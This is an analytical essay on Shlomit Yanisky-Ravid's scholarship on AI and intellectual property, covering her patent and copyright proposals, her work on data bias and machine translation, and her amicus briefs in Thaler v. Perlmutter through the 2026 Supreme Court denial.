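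The two articles are hard to reconcile. Their premises are almost the same, yet the copyright article creates a new right for the user while the patent article abolishes a right. A footnote in Yanisky-Ravid's copyright article already refers to the patent article as forthcoming and summarises its conclusion, so the difference does not reflect a later change of mind. One possible reason for it is that a patent can stop someone who makes the same invention independently, while copyright only stops copying, so an unnecessary patent does more harm. But this does not explain why the articles treat accountability differently. If users can be held accountable for a dangerous AI-made product without owning a patent on it, they can be held accountable for an infringing picture without owning the copyright.

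Burk (2021), who cites the patent article, rejects the idea that AI has made patent law obsolete. He thinks much of the writing on AI inventions is sensational, and that courts and the Patent Office can handle these inventions using the discretion they already have. His argument is more convincing when people use AI as part of their research than when no person did the inventing, because then a legislature or court still has to decide whether the law requires a human inventor.

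Yanisky-Ravid soon abandoned her 2018 position. During the COVID-19 pandemic, *Summoning a New Artificial Intelligence Patent Model* (Yanisky-Ravid and Jin, 2020) proposed a separate patent track for creative AI systems and the inventions they make. It rejects the "complete abandonment" of AI-related patents, which is close to what she had argued for two years earlier. It also treats the many contributors as investors whom the patent should encourage, whereas in 2018 she had cited them as a reason for having no patent.

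On the new track, the skilled person in the test for obviousness would be someone "using an ordinary AI tool". The test would be harder to pass, since more things are obvious to someone with such a tool. Applicants whose systems are too opaque to describe could deposit a working model, as inventors already do with microorganisms. Bhandari (2021), in *Summoning a New Artificial Intelligence Patent Model*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also mentions faster examination using AI tools and a shorter patent term. These rules are more practical than the 2018 proposal, and the shorter term reduces the burden on the public.

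Other scholars remain divided between her two positions. Bayındır and Danaher (2025), in *Why We Should Recognize AI as an Inventor*, report a consensus in test cases and official guidance that only humans can be inventors, and argue that this consensus will hold back innovation. De Rassenfosse (2026), in *Patents after the Invention Machine*, is closer to Yanisky-Ravid's 2018 position. He warns that when ideas become cheap to produce, patents may reward companies for inventions that would have appeared anyway. He makes an exception for industries such as pharmaceuticals, where turning an idea into a product remains very expensive. A patent there can pay for clinical trials even if the molecule cost almost nothing to find, and neither a head start nor a licence agreement is an obvious replacement.

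## Data, bias and the Thaler copyright case, 2019 to 2026

In 2019, while running the AI project at Fordham, Yanisky-Ravid published two articles about the data that AI systems learn from. She returned to the subject of ownership in January 2024, when she began arguing in court for copyright in AI-generated works.

### Opening the data to inspection

In *Equality and Privacy by Design*, Yanisky-Ravid and Hallisey argue that bias in AI systems comes mainly from the training data, not the algorithm. For example, if a company trains a hiring program on records of past hires, and a former manager preferred men, the program will learn to prefer men. An expert who read only the code might find nothing wrong, because the same code would give fairer results with fairer records.

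Their model therefore requires firms to disclose their data instead of their software. A public or private auditor would examine the data, and a firm that passed would receive a certificate it could show to customers. A "safe harbour" would encourage firms to take part by giving those that followed the rules some protection from legal liability. "By design" means that a firm should deal with discrimination and privacy while it is building a system, before anyone complains.

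This is more useful than publishing the code of a neural network, which reveals little about what the network has learned. But it is hard to see what standard the auditor should apply. Even if the hiring records in the example are complete and accurate, they are still the source of the bias, and someone has to decide how far the firm should correct them. A generous safe harbour could also protect a firm whose certified data still led to discrimination.

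### Machine translation

Yanisky-Ravid wrote the second article, *From the Myth of Babel to Google Translate* (2019), with Cynthia Martens, a professional translator and a fellow of the Fordham project. The article repeats the claim about data and applies it to online translation. One of its examples is a finding by James Zou and Londa Schiebinger that Google Translate turned "she said" into "he said" in Spanish news articles. Each wrong "he" that reaches the web can become training data for later systems, which makes the error more likely.

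Google responded by offering both a masculine and a feminine translation for a few language pairs. This changes what the program displays, so a firm can sometimes reduce bias without first fixing the data.

People who translate into a language they do not know cannot notice such errors. This is a problem for the AI work made for hire model, which relies on the user's control of the system. The translation article would place most of the new duties on software companies and lawmakers. Yanisky-Ravid's 2017 article left room for exceptions, but translation is a very common use of AI to treat as an exception.

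The US copyright statute treats a translation as a "derivative work", a new work based on an existing one, which only the owner of the original can authorise. Yanisky-Ravid and Martens therefore conclude that people who paste protected text into a translation service have become "inadvertent infringers". They doubt that fair use is a reliable defence, because the services are commercial, set no limit on how much people translate, and may replace a translation that the author could have sold.

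They overstate this when they write that the services turn "virtually all users" into infringers, since they also accept that many individual uses are undoubtedly fair. Someone who translates a news article to read it is probably in little legal danger. Their complaint is stronger against the companies, which earn money from authors' works without paying for them.

They want lawmakers to specify how much material, and what kind, a service may translate automatically. "Digital traffic lights", such as a tag in a web page's code, would let authors permit or refuse translation. Services would have to build the limits into their software, and WIPO would draw up international guidelines. The tag comes from a 2007 article by Eric Ketzan, who had already noted that users could get around it by pasting the text into the translation box. Strict limits would also hurt readers of less common languages,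 who may have no other translation. Yanisky-Ravid had put access first when she wrote about blind readers, but here she gives more weight to authors.

### Thaler's application

Thaler had built an AI system he called the Creativity Machine. In May 2019, he applied to register a picture it had made, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", as Judge Patricia Millett recounts in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). He named the machine as the author and himself as the owner, and wrote that the machine had created the picture autonomously.

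The Copyright Office refused to register Thaler's picture because no human had created it. Thaler twice asked the Office to reconsider, and both times he confirmed that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship". He argued that the human authorship requirement was unlawful. He also claimed, unsuccessfully, that the picture was a work made for hire.

In 2023 a federal district court in Washington upheld the refusal. Thaler had by then also argued that he was the author himself because he had instructed and directed the machine, but the court held that he had raised this argument too late. That left the higher courts with the hardest version of his case, a picture with no human author.

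### The first brief and the appeals court

Yanisky-Ravid joined the case on appeal with an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party. She and her colleagues filed *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Appellant and Urging Reversal* (Yanisky-Ravid, Chen and colleagues, 2024) on 26 January. The other signers included Ge Chen, who teaches information law at Durham University; Elisa Shupe, a disabled veteran who writes with ChatGPT; and Lawrence Lessig of Harvard, a founding board member of Creative Commons, which offers free licences to authors who want others to reuse their work.

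They argued that copyright law had always adapted to new technology, that the American economy needed protection for AI-generated works, and that disabled artists would suffer without it. None of the brief's headings refers to work made for hire.

According to the brief's biography of Yanisky-Ravid, Judge Katherine Forrest "lauds" her as the foremost thinker on AI and copyright. The biography places this praise "within the U.S. Copyright Association" and gives no date.

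The appeals court ruled against Thaler on 18 March 2025. The Copyright Act does not define "author", so Millett examined how the statute uses the word. An author can own property, sign a transfer and leave rights to a widow, widower or children. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. Millett concluded that these provisions together make sense only if authors are human, though she did not treat any one of them as essential, since an author may have no children. The statute also treats machines as tools wherever it mentions them.

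Thaler replied that companies can be authors under the work made for hire rule. Millett pointed out that under the statute an employer is only "considered the author". In her view, this wording lets the rights in a human-created work pass at once to the employer. The work must first be a "work of authorship", which requires a human creator. This obstacle had led Yanisky-Ravid to ask for legislation in 2017.

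Millett also rejected the argument about incentives. Machines do not respond to them, she wrote, and people can still get copyright in works they make with the help of AI. If the rule ever discouraged creative work, Congress could change it.

Millett quoted the amicus brief once, where its signers called the Copyright Office's guidelines "somewhat paradoxical" for requiring proof of human contribution to works that AI had generated. She replied that such disagreements were "neither here nor there", because Thaler had named a machine as the only author.

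### The Supreme Court brief

Thaler asked the Supreme Court to hear the case in October 2025. According to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v Perlmutter*, he asked whether AI output can have copyright "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". On 31 October, 14 academics, researchers and lawyers, along with a legal clinic at Penn State, filed a brief supporting him. In *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, Yanisky-Ravid, Lessig and colleagues repeat many of the earlier points and devote much more space to Yanisky-Ravid's own theory.

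They first argue that without copyright, competitors could copy AI-generated works freely, and companies would invest less or move to countries that protect such works. They note that copyright industries contributed about $3.37 trillion to the US economy in 2023, and that 78 per cent of respondents to a McKinsey survey used AI in at least one business function. These figures show that copyright and AI both matter economically, but not how much copyright in AI-generated works would add. Businesses adopted AI this quickly while the Copyright Office was refusing to register works made by AI alone, which suggests that they did not need the extra incentive.

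The argument about disabled artists is more persuasive. Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues give the example of Sean Aaberg, a board game illustrator who used AI to continue his career after a stroke. His experience is a good reason to protect pictures that people shape with AI tools. It supports Thaler's claim much less, because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that his machine worked autonomously.

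The brief goes further on work made for hire than her 2017 article, in which she asked Congress to change the statute. She and her co-signers call the rule "a practical answer already codified into law", which the Court could apply without waiting for Congress. They do not explain how an AI system could meet the existing definitions. They also give ownership to "end-users or owners" of AI systems, while in 2017 she chose the user. The difference did not matter for Thaler, who was the programmer, owner and user.

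They next criticize the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), a report that followed more than 10,000 public comments. By their account, the Office denies protection when the user cannot control or predict the expression that the system produces. They reply that copyright has never required predictability, since a jazz musician who improvises and a wildlife photographer who waits for an animal to move are both authors.

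This is a good answer to a rule based on predictability alone, but a weaker one on control, because the musician still plays every note. It also fits badly with *Generating Rembrandt*, where she used unpredictability to argue against treating programmers as authors, whereas in the brief Thaler's programming and training of the machine count in favour of his authorship.

The brief then argues in the alternative that the machine can be the author if it did "the lion's share" of the creative work. Lawyers often argue this way, but these two arguments depend on opposite accounts of the same picture. In the first, Thaler controlled the result, and in the second he contributed very little. The precedent, *Rearden v. Disney*, is also a poor fit. The brief attributes it to the federal appeals court for the western states but cites a decision of a district court in California. As the brief describes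 the principle, copyright in a program may extend to the program's output. That would favour the software's owner, the result Yanisky-Ravid had opposed in 2017, and would not make the software an author.

### Foreign law

The brief warns that the United States is falling behind other countries. Ireland, New Zealand, India, South Africa and Hong Kong all have rules like the British one, which favours whoever arranged for a computer-generated work to be made. Courts in Beijing and Changshu have protected AI-generated images because the people who wrote the prompts made creative choices. An Arkansas law gives the person who prompts an AI system ownership of the output.

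These examples support her view that a user can own such works, but none of them makes a machine the author. Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that India's Copyright Office rejected an application naming Thaler's AI system DABUS as the author after Thaler refused to amend it. He might have succeeded by naming a human.

The Chinese rulings are also closer to American law than the brief suggests, because they rest on human input. A footnote in the brief mentions another Chinese ruling that went against a user who had contributed too little. The brief acknowledges that EU member states generally require a human author. Arkansas, as a state, cannot grant the federal copyright that Thaler wanted.

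### Deference and earlier registrations

In the brief's last argument, Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues say that the appeals court upheld the refusal by deferring to the Copyright Office, despite the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024). That decision ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which US courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and required judges to interpret statutes for themselves.

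That is wrong, because Millett cited *Loper Bright*, said the court would use its independent judgment, and began with the text of the statute. She gave the Office's views some weight because it had required a human author since 1973, and she inferred that Congress had accepted this meaning when it used the word "author" again in the 1976 Act. *Loper Bright* does not forbid this inference, which is about what Congress meant in 1976, though one could argue that three years was too short for the meaning to become settled.

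The brief also wrongly states that there "appears to be no case" in which a US work using AI has received copyright protection, even with a substantial human contribution. In 2023 the Copyright Office protected the text and arrangement of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated images, and refused protection only for the images (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). The brief cites this decision as a refusal and omits the protection the Office granted. Seven months before the brief, Millett had also written that the Office registers works by human authors who use AI.

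A narrower claim would have been easier to defend. Users have found it very hard to register copyright in the AI-generated images themselves, even after long work on the prompts.

### The Supreme Court's refusal and the law in 2026

In January 2026 the government asked the Supreme Court not to take the case. The Court refused it on 2 March without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). According to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026), people on both sides of the debate had wanted the Court to clarify the law. The refusal leaves the appeals court's ruling in force but is not a ruling on the merits, so another appeals court could still disagree.

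None has done so. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) describes it as apparently settled that AI cannot be the author. It is still unclear how much a person must contribute to claim authorship of a work made with AI. According to Mills's October 2026 summary of the Copyright Office's position, selecting and modifying the material can count, but prompts alone do not.

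*Allen v. Perlmutter*, a case in the federal district court in Colorado, tests that position. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He says he wrote more than 600 prompts. The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* reports that he did not mention AI in his application, but the Office already knew about the picture because of the prize. The Office refused to register the work unless he limited his claim to his own contributions.

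The U.S. Copyright Office defended the refusal in its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 16 January, which asks the court to decide the case without a trial. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the case as still undecided in July.

*Allen* matters more than *Thaler* for Yanisky-Ravid's practical aim, because Allen is an ordinary user who neither built nor trained the system. If he wins, he will own the picture as its author, and users like him will not need to be compared to employers. If he loses, they will need legislation, as she argued in 2017. The Copyright Office has advised Congress against changing the law on this point.

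### Present posts

The January 2024 brief describes Yanisky-Ravid as a senior member of the law faculty at Ono and head of its graduate programme in commercial law and technology. It also lists her Fordham and Yale posts, but it introduces the list with the words "include or have included", so she may not have held all of them at the time.

She is also a member of the American Law Institute. According to the same brief, she sits on the boards of the Global IP Alliance and of an intellectual property and innovation programme at Penn State Dickinson Law, whose clinic joined her brief to the Supreme Court in 2025.
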